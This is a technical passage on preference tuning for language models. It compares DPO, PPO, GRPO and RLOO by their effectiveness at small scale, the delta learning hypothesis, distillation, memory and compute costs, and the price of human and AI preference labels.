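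The right setting also depends on what the developer wants to improve. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored best on the fixed benchmarks at a learning rate ten times higher than the best one for the chat tests. Results on the fixed benchmarks also often disagreed with one another, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.27, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 among the chat tests. This is partly because the fixed benchmarks measure things as different as school maths, common sense and truthfulness. A developer who wants a better chat assistant should therefore use several chat tests to choose the setting, and the fixed benchmarks to check that nothing important has got worse.

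Even that may fail for the smallest models. At 0.6 billion parameters, the two judges' Elo rankings had a correlation of −0.73. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the answers were too similar to tell apart. But with nine settings, chance alone would seldom produce a correlation that negative, so the judges may also have rewarded different qualities. Native readers would need to rate the answers to settle this.

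Given these results, there is little alternative to searching for settings on the target model and data, but the search can use partial runs. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings was already similar to the final ranking, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.90.

### Models under 1 billion parameters

DPO added far less in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, in which Feng and Yang tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The model's main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Supervised tuning on 283,000 labelled examples reached 89.87% accuracy, and DPO afterwards raised this to 90.05%. The gain is about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set, and it comes from a single run. Feng and Yang also used the development set to pick the best version of each model. DPO without supervised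 tuning reached 89.46%.

The task explains why the methods came out so close. There are only two possible answers, so naming the right one also identifies the wrong one, and a preference pair contains nothing that the label doesn't. Suppose the model gives the correct label a score $z_c$ and the wrong label a score $z_r$. The probability of the correct label is then $p_c = \sigma(z_c - z_r)$, and supervised tuning minimises $-\log p_c$. Feng and Yang wrote their DPO loss without a reference model:

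$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\log p_c - \log p_r]\big) = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[z_c - z_r]\big).$$

This equals the supervised loss when $\beta = 1$. At 0.2, the value they used, it differs only in how much weight it gives easy and hard examples.

The experiment also shows that a weak baseline makes preference tuning look more effective than it is. After three passes of supervised tuning, the model scored about 89.2%, and DPO from such a checkpoint reached 89.8%, an apparent gain of about half a point. Most of that gain could have come from further supervised tuning.

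Feng and Yang's second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. Each preference pair had Shakespeare's continuation as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. With 65 to 97 pairs, DPO raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 100, about as much as the score varied when the same model regenerated its poems with different random seeds. With 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts, DPO didn't improve the score. The score measured overlap with Shakespeare's text, which supervised tuning had already trained the model to reproduce.

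Which weights were trained mattered more than which loss was used. After supervised tuning, full fine-tuning scored 89.87% on the question task and a rank-8 adapter scored 87.70%. DPO added 0.8 points to the adapter's score, narrowing the gap slightly. The adapter's learning rate in the main comparison was only four times the rate for full fine-tuning, so a poorly chosen rate may explain some of the gap.

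Yao and colleagues found little benefit even in open-ended chat, where preference pairs ought to help more. DPO raised their 0.5-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate from 32.9% by 1.5 points, less than one standard deviation, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.4% to 15.0%. Of the eight losses they tried, including DPO, six raised the ordinary win rate but only one raised the length-controlled rate. In another chat test, the models improved most in areas such as writing and role-play, and little or not at all in coding and in extracting facts from a text.

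Size is only one of the differences between these studies and the 4-billion-parameter result. Feng and Yang's preference pairs repeated the supervised labels. Yao and colleagues started from a published chat model that had already been tuned extensively, which left less room for improvement. Mahadik and colleagues used a large and varied set of pairs on a model that had only had supervised tuning. Nobody in these studies tested the same task and data at both 0.1 and 4 billion parameters, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to size. The results do show that pairs that repeat the supervised labels are likely to add little.

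### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference between a better and a worse answer, even if both are worse than what it would write itself. Supervised tuning on the better answer would pull the model down to that answer's level, but preference tuning can take the model beyond it, as long as the better answer improves on the worse one in a useful way.

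Their clearest demonstration used a trivial feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B originally wrote 5.9 headings on average. Supervised tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it stayed close to the original, at 6.1.

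The next experiments tested general quality. In two of them, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. In a third, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Chosen answers | Before | After supervised tuning on chosen answers | After DPO on pairs |
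|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | From weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | From weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO's gains are small, but its results differ strikingly from those of supervised tuning on the same answers. Reversing the pairs in the third experiment lowered the average to 63.2, so DPO training by itself didn't produce the gain.

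The largest test started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had built its own preference pairs from the answers of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues instead marked every answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and every answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original pairs. Even pairs that favored the 1.5B model's answers over those of a 0.5B model raised the average to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself averaged only 45.8.

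A simplified mathematical model shows how this can work. Let the student and two teachers be linear classifiers, each described by a vector of weights, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's vector and the true one. Preferring the better teacher's labels moves the student, on average, along the difference between the teachers' vectors. That difference points partly towards the truth whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, however poor both teachers are. The student improves if

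$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 E,$$

where $\alpha_0$ describes the student and $E$ measures how far the teachers' difference reinforces the student's existing errors. If the errors are unrelated, $E$ is close to zero when the vectors have many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Real language models learn from much the same web text, so their errors may well be related, and the theory can't promise that a given pair of teachers will help.

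Geng and colleagues tuned Tülu on preference pairs from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Larger gaps in quality gave better results up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, after which the benefit levelled off. But training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both kinds of answer were much better than Tülu's own, and both became less likely during training, so Tülu may have unlearned good behaviour.

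The stronger teacher in a pair can also be worse in one particular quality. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model at most things, but it is easier to jailbreak, meaning that users can more easily get around its refusals by rewording a request. After training with these two models as teachers, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original preference pairs also lowered it, to 79.1.

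Newer tests have found smaller gains. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tuned models including Qwen2 1.5B and Mistral 7B on pairs in which an answer from Qwen3 4B or 32B was preferred to one from Qwen3 0.6B. Average benchmark scores changed by between about −1.0 and +1.6 points. The supervised version of OLMo 2 1B gained about 0.5 and 0.7 points with prompts designed for that model. Using a larger and a smaller model from one family is an easy first way to make pairs, but Tülu's six-point gain isn't typical.

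### Style, length and ability

An average over many tests can hide what kind of improvement took place. These are the changes in Tülu's scores after DPO on the Qwen 2.5 pairs:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.2 | 36.1 | +23.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.2 | 42.6 | +11.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 57.7 | +10.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.0 | 83.4 | +7.4 |
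| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.3 | 78.6 | +7.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | +3.3 |
| PopQA (facts) | 29.6 | 31.7 | +2.1 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 79.8 | 81.7 | +1.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 61.2 | 62.0 | +0.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 69.4 | +0.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.4 | −1.8 |

The chat test, AlpacaEval, alone accounts for more than a third of the average gain. Longer answers probably don't explain its share, because this version of the test corrects for length and the chosen answers were on average shorter than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777). When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the same answers, the model trained on the new labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer and did worse on AlpacaEval.

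The maths gains are harder to classify. Geng and colleagues read through the preference pairs and found some in which the chosen answer worked through a problem and the rejected one gave only the result. A model that learns to write out its steps will get more problems right without learning any new mathematics. This is partly a change of style, but it still benefits users. Factual knowledge improved much less, and coding and general reasoning hardly changed.

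For other models, the chat tests give conflicting results. When Mahadik and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the nine settings ranked almost identically on three chat tests, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, but tended to rank in the opposite order on AlpacaEval. They suspect this is because AlpacaEval's judge answers with a single token and gives no reasons. AlpacaEval is also the only one of the four tests that they list with a length-controlled score, so the other three may have been rewarding longer answers. Developers can check for this by reporting the average answer length before and after DPO next to every win rate.

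### Distillation from a larger model

Preference tuning competes for the same budget as distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The simplest form of distillation is supervised tuning on the teacher's answers. It needs no rejected answers and works with any teacher whose answers the developer can obtain and legally use.

Geng and colleagues compared supervised tuning on a teacher's answers with DPO, starting from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B. Supervised tuning helped only when the teacher was stronger than Tülu, and it helped more as the teacher improved. But copying answers from Qwen 2.5 72B gave a smaller gain than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model. Tülu had already learned from GPT-4o's answers and human-written ones, however, so it had less to gain from imitation than a base model would.

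*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same limit in a reasoning model. Further supervised tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. Its developers then got a useful signal for DPO by reusing those texts as the preferred responses and pairing them with much poorer rejected responses from a weaker model.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small models can learn more from the short reasoning of a less capable teacher model than from the long, elaborate reasoning of a leading one. A developer with a fixed budget could try a medium-sized teacher before paying for the largest.

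On-policy distillation avoids some of this mismatch. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines it, the student $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $\hat y$, and at every token training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher $\pi_T$. The aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big).$$

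The student thus learns how the teacher would have continued from the student's own mistakes. It gets guidance at every token, whereas a preference label gives only one bit for a pair of answers. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so many commercial models can't be used as teachers, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

Distillation and DPO also work together. In the usual method, described in *daDPO* (2025), the student first learns to copy the teacher's answers. DPO then treats the teacher's answer to each prompt as chosen and the student's as rejected. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* that knowing only which answer is better often gives a small model too little to learn from. They add the teacher's estimate of each answer's quality to the DPO loss and report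 better results across several model sizes.

In DPO, a model may learn more from rejecting a smaller model's wrong answers than from rejecting its own. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 76,000 programming answers from GPT-4o. They then ran DPO on 24,000 more, using wrong answers from various models as the rejected ones. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of new problems when the rejected answers came from its original version, and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

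The proposed explanation is that a good student model's mistakes share most of their content with the correct answer, so training that makes the mistakes less likely also makes much of the correct content less likely. In support of this, rejected answers to which the student assigned a low probability worked better than more probable ones from the same source. The rejected answers still had to resemble code. Wrong programs written for other problems helped more than gibberish of the same length, which added little beyond further training on the chosen answers. These results cover only code and maths in models of at least 7 billion parameters, so whether a smaller chat model would benefit in the same way is an open question.

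If a developer has access to a larger model, it makes sense to train the small model on its answers first, for as long as held-out results keep improving. The developer can then build preference pairs, using the best of those answers as the chosen responses and a smaller model's answers as the rejected ones.

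## Computing costs compared with full RLHF

Full RLHF with PPO requires a lot of computing because it keeps four models in memory and generates and scores new answers throughout training. Adapters eliminate most of that memory use. DPO avoids generating and scoring answers only if the preference pairs already exist, because a team that makes its own pairs has to do the same work.

### How PPO, RLOO and GRPO use a score

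Once the reward model has scored a batch of answers, the policy takes one or more training steps on the batch. At each step, PPO divides every token's current probability by its probability when the policy wrote it. With $w_t$ for this ratio, PPO maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. This limit lets PPO reuse a batch for several steps without moving the policy too far.

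PPO uses the critic to calculate each token's advantage. The critic predicts the final score from the prompt and the tokens so far, and the simplest advantage is the actual score minus the prediction just before the token. Suppose "sees neste gang" scores 2.0, and the critic predicted 0.7 before the first word and 1.8 after it. "Sees" then has an advantage of 1.3 and "neste" only 0.2, so most of the credit goes to the word that made the answer idiomatic. PPO usually also uses the critic's later predictions, which reduces noise but carries over the critic's errors. The critic normally starts as a copy of the reward model and is trained alongside the policy.

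REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), like GRPO, replaces the critic with the scores of a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, the advantages are

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If four answers score 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.0, the best one has an advantage of 2.0 under RLOO and 1.41 under GRPO. The two methods differ mainly in GRPO's division by $\sigma_r$. Without it, GRPO's advantage would be 1.5, which is RLOO's multiplied by $1 - 1/G$.

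Dividing by the standard deviation matters more with a reward model than with a maths checker. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, a group of up to 16 containing both kinds has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Finely graded scores have no such minimum. Four answers scoring 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 would get exactly the same GRPO advantages as the four above, even though the reward model scores them almost equally. In one of the paper's simulated control tasks with graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation made GRPO fall behind. RLOO, or GRPO without the division, is therefore a sensible choice for preference scores.

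Removing the critic saves the memory and computation needed to train it, but the policy still has to generate every answer one token at a time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this generation step as the main bottleneck in both PPO and GRPO. DPO doesn't generate answers during training, so its hardware requirements are much closer to those of supervised fine-tuning.

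### What has to fit in memory

Training a weight takes far more memory than using it. According to *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026), standard training stores 14 bytes per weight: a 2-byte working copy, a 4-byte copy precise enough to register small updates, and 8 bytes of running averages for the optimiser. A frozen weight takes only 2 bytes. The table applies these figures to a policy of 7 billion parameters, with a reward model and critic of the same size.

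| Method | Models | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Adapters with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | 98 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| DPO | Policy, reference | 112 GB | 28 GB | 14 GB |
| RLOO, GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model | 126 GB | 42 GB | 28 GB |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, critic | 224 GB | 56 GB | 28 GB |

The table leaves out the adapters, which add well under 1 GB each at rank 16. It also leaves out gradients and activations. Activations are the intermediate results that training keeps for each answer. They grow with the length of the answers and the number processed at once, and can take as much memory as the models. Many programs also keep a separate copy of the policy for writing answers, at 2 bytes per parameter.

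The last column depends on switching adapters off, which Santacroce and colleagues call dynamic LoRA. With the policy's adapter off, the remaining frozen weights are the reference model. Switching off the critic's adapter likewise leaves the reward model, because the critic started as a copy of it. PPO then needs two full models in memory instead of four. In their tests, this saved about 20% of memory without any loss in performance.

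The frozen weights must be those of the supervised model. A developer who used an adapter for supervised tuning has to merge it into the weights and then start a new one. If the developer kept training the old adapter, switching it off would bring back the base model, and the KL penalty would pull the policy towards a model that can't hold a conversation. With DPO, the developer can also save memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, storing them, and unloading the model before training begins, because the preference pairs don't change.

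### Measured savings from adapters

In 2023, Santacroce and colleagues measured the memory use of PPO on Llama 7B with eight 80 GB graphics cards. Full fine-tuning didn't fit, so they estimated its memory use by scaling up measurements from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The figures are per card.

| Version of PPO | Answers processed at once | Memory for models | Total memory | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
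| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 112 GB | 220 GB | Not measured |
| Adapters, four separate models | 1 | 53 GB | 68 GB | 18.75 s |
| Adapters, one shared model | 4 | 16 GB | 71 GB | 6.47 s |

Hydra-PPO, the version in the last row, goes further than switching adapters off. It combines supervised tuning and reward-model training in one network with two final layers, one for predicting tokens and one for scoring. PPO then adds an adapter for the policy and another for the critic. Sharing cut the memory for models by 70%, and the team used the freed memory to process four answers at once instead of one. The larger batch probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The time to write and score an answer fell from 17.2 seconds to 4.9, while the training step took about 1.5 seconds either way.

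Sharing one model didn't harm Llama 7B's performance. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4 gave Hydra-PPO a win rate of 55.5% against the other versions, compared with 50.7% for adapters on separate models and 48.6% for supervised tuning. These win rates don't correct for length, and PPO tended to make answers longer.

The order was different at 1.3 billion parameters, where separate models reached 56.6%, the shared model 52.3% and ordinary supervised tuning 49.1%. The shared model was already behind before PPO, scoring only 43.5% after its supervised stage. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a model of this size has too little capacity to learn writing and scoring together. Sharing also saves less memory at this size, because four separate copies of the model take up only about 10 GB.

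In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning across a wider range of tasks. They trained reward models and policies for summarisation, giving harmless and helpful answers, operating a phone and answering questions about images. They used a critic, but their algorithm was simpler than PPO.

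With adapters, reward-model training used 43% to 74% of the memory that full fine-tuning needed and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. Reinforcement learning used 74% to 80% of the memory and ran at most 1.3 times as fast. The savings are smaller in reinforcement learning because adapters shrink only the trained part, while the frozen models stay the same size and generating answers takes as long as before.

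The larger models performed about as well with adapters as with full fine-tuning. On summaries of Reddit posts, with adapters, the largest of three PaLM 2 models won 86.5% of its comparisons and the middle one won 79.5%, compared with 87.0% and 77.7% with full fine-tuning. The smallest won 31.7% with adapters and 48.4% with full fine-tuning, although both beat supervised tuning at 16.0%. On a second summarisation task, using adapters lowered the smallest model's score by only two points, and on harmlessness it did not lower the score.

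Google did not publish parameter counts for these models, so the results don't show at what size the risk begins. The adapters covered only the attention matrices, and adapting the feed-forward matrices too might have reduced the loss. Still, the results support the earlier advice to compare adapters with full fine-tuning below about 2 billion parameters.

The memory needed for full fine-tuning is also falling. For a 7.6-billion-parameter model, Chung and Du cut it from the standard 113 GiB, which includes a copy of the model for writing answers, to 18 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) They store the gradient and the optimiser's averages only along the 128 most important directions in each layer's inputs, which preserves about 45% of the gradient's squared size. Unlike an adapter, the method uses new directions as training proceeds, so the total change to a matrix isn't limited to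 128 directions. They also replace the precise 4-byte copy of each weight with half a byte that records its rounding error.

The compressed version averaged 43.0% on six maths tests, compared with 40.1% for ordinary full fine-tuning. It fits on one RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB of memory, and the whole run cost $4.71. However, this run used a program to check the answers, while preference tuning would also need memory for a reward model. Training already peaked at about 24 GB, so only a small reward model would fit.

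### GPU-hours for supervised tuning, DPO, GRPO and PPO

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, report training times for three methods on one task. They trained Llama and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to compare two texts and extract the statements that agree, that conflict, or that have no counterpart in the other text. All runs used rank-16 adapters and three passes over the data. The last column gives the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score for finding conflicts. With the best prompt and no training, that model scored 22.7.

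| Method | H100 cards | Hours | GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 11.0 | 11 | 50.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 32.6 | 33 | 18.6 |
| GRPO | 2 to 4 | About 80 | 160 to 320 | 39.5 |

A run costs roughly $30 with supervised tuning, $90 with DPO and $450 to $900 with GRPO, assuming an H100 costs about $2.80 an hour, the price implied by Chung and Du's figures. Hossain and Karmaker don't break the times down by model size, but an 8-billion-parameter model would presumably take longer. The extra computing brought no benefit here because every text pair had a correct answer to copy, and preference tuning is meant for tasks without one.

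The GRPO runs also needed no reward model, because a short program computed the reward, nine tenths of it from accuracy and one tenth from correct formatting. *Range-GRPO* (2026) compares its method with one that uses a trained reward model. The competing method used four cards for the policy and a fifth for the reward model, and took 19.0 hours, including 2.6 hours to prepare the reward model. Range-GRPO took 16.3 hours on four cards, which the policy shared with a judge.

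Whether a critic is worth the extra computation depends mostly on batch size. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model for maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter model for tasks in a computer terminal. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, and needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. With those hours included, GRPO needed 2.4 times as many GPU-hours as PPO, rather than 3.8 times. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods scored the same, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute.

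They explain the pattern by how well an update points in the ideal direction. The expected cosine of the angle between the two is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of attempts, $\nu$ measures the noise in a single attempt, and $c$ is the best alignment that any batch could reach. A critic lowers $\nu$, but its errors can also lower $c$. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise and can't repair a low $c$, so GRPO catches up as batches grow. The noise also rises with the length of the task. For a simulated running robot, GRPO's $\nu$ was 144 with 5 steps and 4,032 with 200. If $c$ is 1, a batch of 1,024 gives a cosine of 0.94 in the short task and 0.45 in the long one.

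Writing a single chat reply is more like solving the maths problems than doing the terminal tasks. In maths, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO matched or beat it with 1,024 or more. A team that can process several hundred answers per update therefore has little reason to add a critic. Neither experiment used human preferences, and the terminal results come from a single training run per condition.

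Generating answers took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in the terminal task, so efficient generation matters. The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Chung and Du timed 100 identical steps of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. On a single H100, their own program took 1.8 hours, compared with 4.6 hours for the widely used TRL, 5.8 hours for verl and 10.5 hours for OpenRLHF. Two RTX 5090s running Oat did the job for $6.42, about half of what TRL cost on the H100.

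### A worked account for a 3-billion-parameter model

Counting arithmetic operations gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the software. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations to process or generate a token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Full fine-tuning takes about $6N$ per token: $2N$ to process the token, $2N$ to pass the error signal back through the layers, and $2N$ to calculate how each weight should change. An adapter avoids nearly all of the last step, leaving about $4N$. The reference model isn't updated, so it adds only $2N$.

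The example follows the recipe in *CROCO* (Zhang et al.), where a model writes 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores them. The example assumes a 3-billion-parameter policy with an adapter and answers of 500 tokens each. The 1.28 million answers contain 640 million tokens. DPO makes one pass over 20,000 pairs, which contain 20 million tokens.

$$\begin{aligned}
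\text{Writing:}\quad & 6.4\times10^{8} \times 2 \times 3\times10^{9} = 3.8\times10^{18}\\
\text{Scoring:}\quad & 6.4\times10^{8} \times 2 \times 8\times10^{9} = 1.0\times10^{19}\\
\text{DPO training:}\quad & 2\times10^{7} \times (4+2) \times 3\times10^{9} = 3.6\times10^{17}
\end{aligned}$$

Preparing the pairs takes about 39 times as many operations as training on them. For $K$ answers per prompt, a policy with $N$ parameters and a reward model with $R$, the ratio is

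$$\frac{K}{6}\left(1+\frac{R}{N}\right).$$

With 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, the ratio falls to 10. With 64 answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, it is 13. With 16 answers and the smaller reward model, it is 3. The scorer is the first thing to shrink, because in this example it uses nearly three times as much compute as the policy. A smaller scorer makes more mistakes, but many of them are harmless because the score gaps in *CROCO*'s pairs are wide.

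The count ignores the prompts and the part of attention whose computation grows faster than the length of the text. Prompts of 200 tokens would lower the ratio only to 36, if the reward model reads the prompt again with every answer. Answer length has a larger effect on total computation. In reinforcement learning, the operations in a training step grow in proportion to the tokens in the prompt and answer (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026, *Cost-Aware Learning*). A policy that learns to write answers twice as long, as Qwen3 8B did when trained against a reward model, therefore needs about twice as much computation per answer.

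An H100 can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Scoring and training can process many tokens at once and might reach 40% of that speed. Writing might reach only 10%, because the card has to reread all the weights from memory for each new token. On these assumptions, writing the answers would take 10.7 hours, scoring them 7.1 hours and training 15 minutes. At $2.80 an hour, the total cost would be about $50.

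The table applies the same rules to reinforcement learning for comparison. It assumes that GRPO and PPO each use eight answers per prompt over 20,000 prompts, with one training step per answer, and that PPO's critic is as large as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The PPO row also includes training the reward model, with an adapter, on the same 20,000 pairs that DPO would use directly. Figures are in units of $10^{18}$ operations.

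| Procedure | Writing | Scoring | Training | Total | Total for nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on ready-made pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| DPO on pairs from 64 own answers | 3.8 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| GRPO with a ready-made reward model | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 28.8 |
| Full RLHF with PPO | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 52.5 |

When both methods start from the same ready-made preference pairs, full RLHF takes about 18 times as many operations as DPO. With a reward model and critic of 3 billion parameters, the factor would be 10. But if DPO is trained on the model's own answers, with 64 generated per prompt, a single run takes more than twice as much computing as full RLHF, though DPO is still simpler and more stable.

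Hossain and Karmaker's training times suggest that the rules are roughly right. DPO processes two answers per prompt at $6N$ operations per token, and supervised tuning processes one at $4N$, so DPO should take three times as long. It took 2.96 times as long, although their software recomputed activations to save memory, which lowers the prediction to 2.7. GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no reward model should take four to five times as many operations as DPO, and it took 5 to 10 times as many GPU-hours. Much of the excess is probably because generating answers is slow.

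### Ready-made pairs and the search for settings

A developer who finds suitable pairs online can skip writing and scoring. In the example, one DPO run would take a quarter of an hour and cost less than a dollar, not counting what somebody else spent to collect the pairs. The search for good settings takes longer than the final run, since trying nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ takes a little over two hours. The ranking of settings is fairly clear after 30% of training, so a developer can run all nine to that point and finish only the best, for a total equivalent to 3.4 full runs.

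The search over settings shifts the comparison with reinforcement learning in DPO's favor, as the last column of the table shows. DPO can use the same pairs with every setting, so the compute-heavy preparation happens only once, while GRPO and PPO have to generate and score new answers each time. With nine settings, DPO on the model's own answers needs a third of the operations of full RLHF and 40% fewer than GRPO. This advantage lasts only while the policy stays the same, because a developer who moves to a new base model has to generate new answers to keep the data on-policy.

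The search also includes testing each candidate, which can take longer than training it. Hossain and Karmaker needed 36 to 44 hours on an H100 to evaluate one model on all four versions of their task, longer than a DPO run on any one version. A few hundred test prompts are enough for a first selection and keep testing time short. A thorough search takes much more computing. Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 GPU-hours for their study of DPO settings, hundreds of times what the whole worked example would need.

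## What preference data costs

Human labels usually cost far more than computing. In the worked example for a 3-billion-parameter model, generating 20,000 preference pairs and training on them cost about $50 in computing. At $1 a label, human annotators would charge $20,000 to label the same pairs.

### DPO needs the same comparisons as full RLHF

DPO needs no reward model, which saves computing and engineering work compared with full RLHF, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) write the training losses of both methods as averages over the same preference pairs.

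For each language, Okapi, one of the multilingual datasets they used, has 52,000 example answers, 42,000 comparisons that can be used for either reward modelling or DPO, and 64,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The prompts need no labels, so a team that paid people for the comparisons would pay the same for labelling with either method. Labelling for DPO could cost more if, as Shi and colleagues argue, it needs more comparisons to learn the same preference.

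The real savings come from the source of the labels, and both methods can use any of the sources in this table.

| Source of labels | Typical size | Cost per pair | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 600 to 1,500 pairs per language in a small project, up to 250,000 in a large one | $0.10 to over $10 | Disagreement, careless reading, a liking for length and formatting |
| Machine-translated English pairs | About 42,000 per language | The price of translation | Unnatural wording, labels that no longer fit, few local topics |
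| Reward model or judge | 20,000 to 50,000 | Usually under $0.01 | The scorer's own biases, weak judgement in some languages |
| Known quality gap | From 100 per language | Almost nothing if both answers exist | Pairs in which the supposedly better answer isn't better |

### What people charge for a comparison

The lowest published price comes from Liu and colleagues, whose trained annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the price from Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words, with 304 words to read per comparison. That estimate excludes the cost of training annotators. *HRLAIF* (2024) paid three annotators per pair, and *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) used crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives general figures for 2026.

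| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 (about $0.90) | About ¥0.01 |
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* | About $0.36 | $0.002 |
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10 to $0.70 | Not given |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 |

Reading time and pay explain much of the range. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to compare two long answers to a difficult question. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At those rates, a seven-minute comparison costs about $3 to $10.

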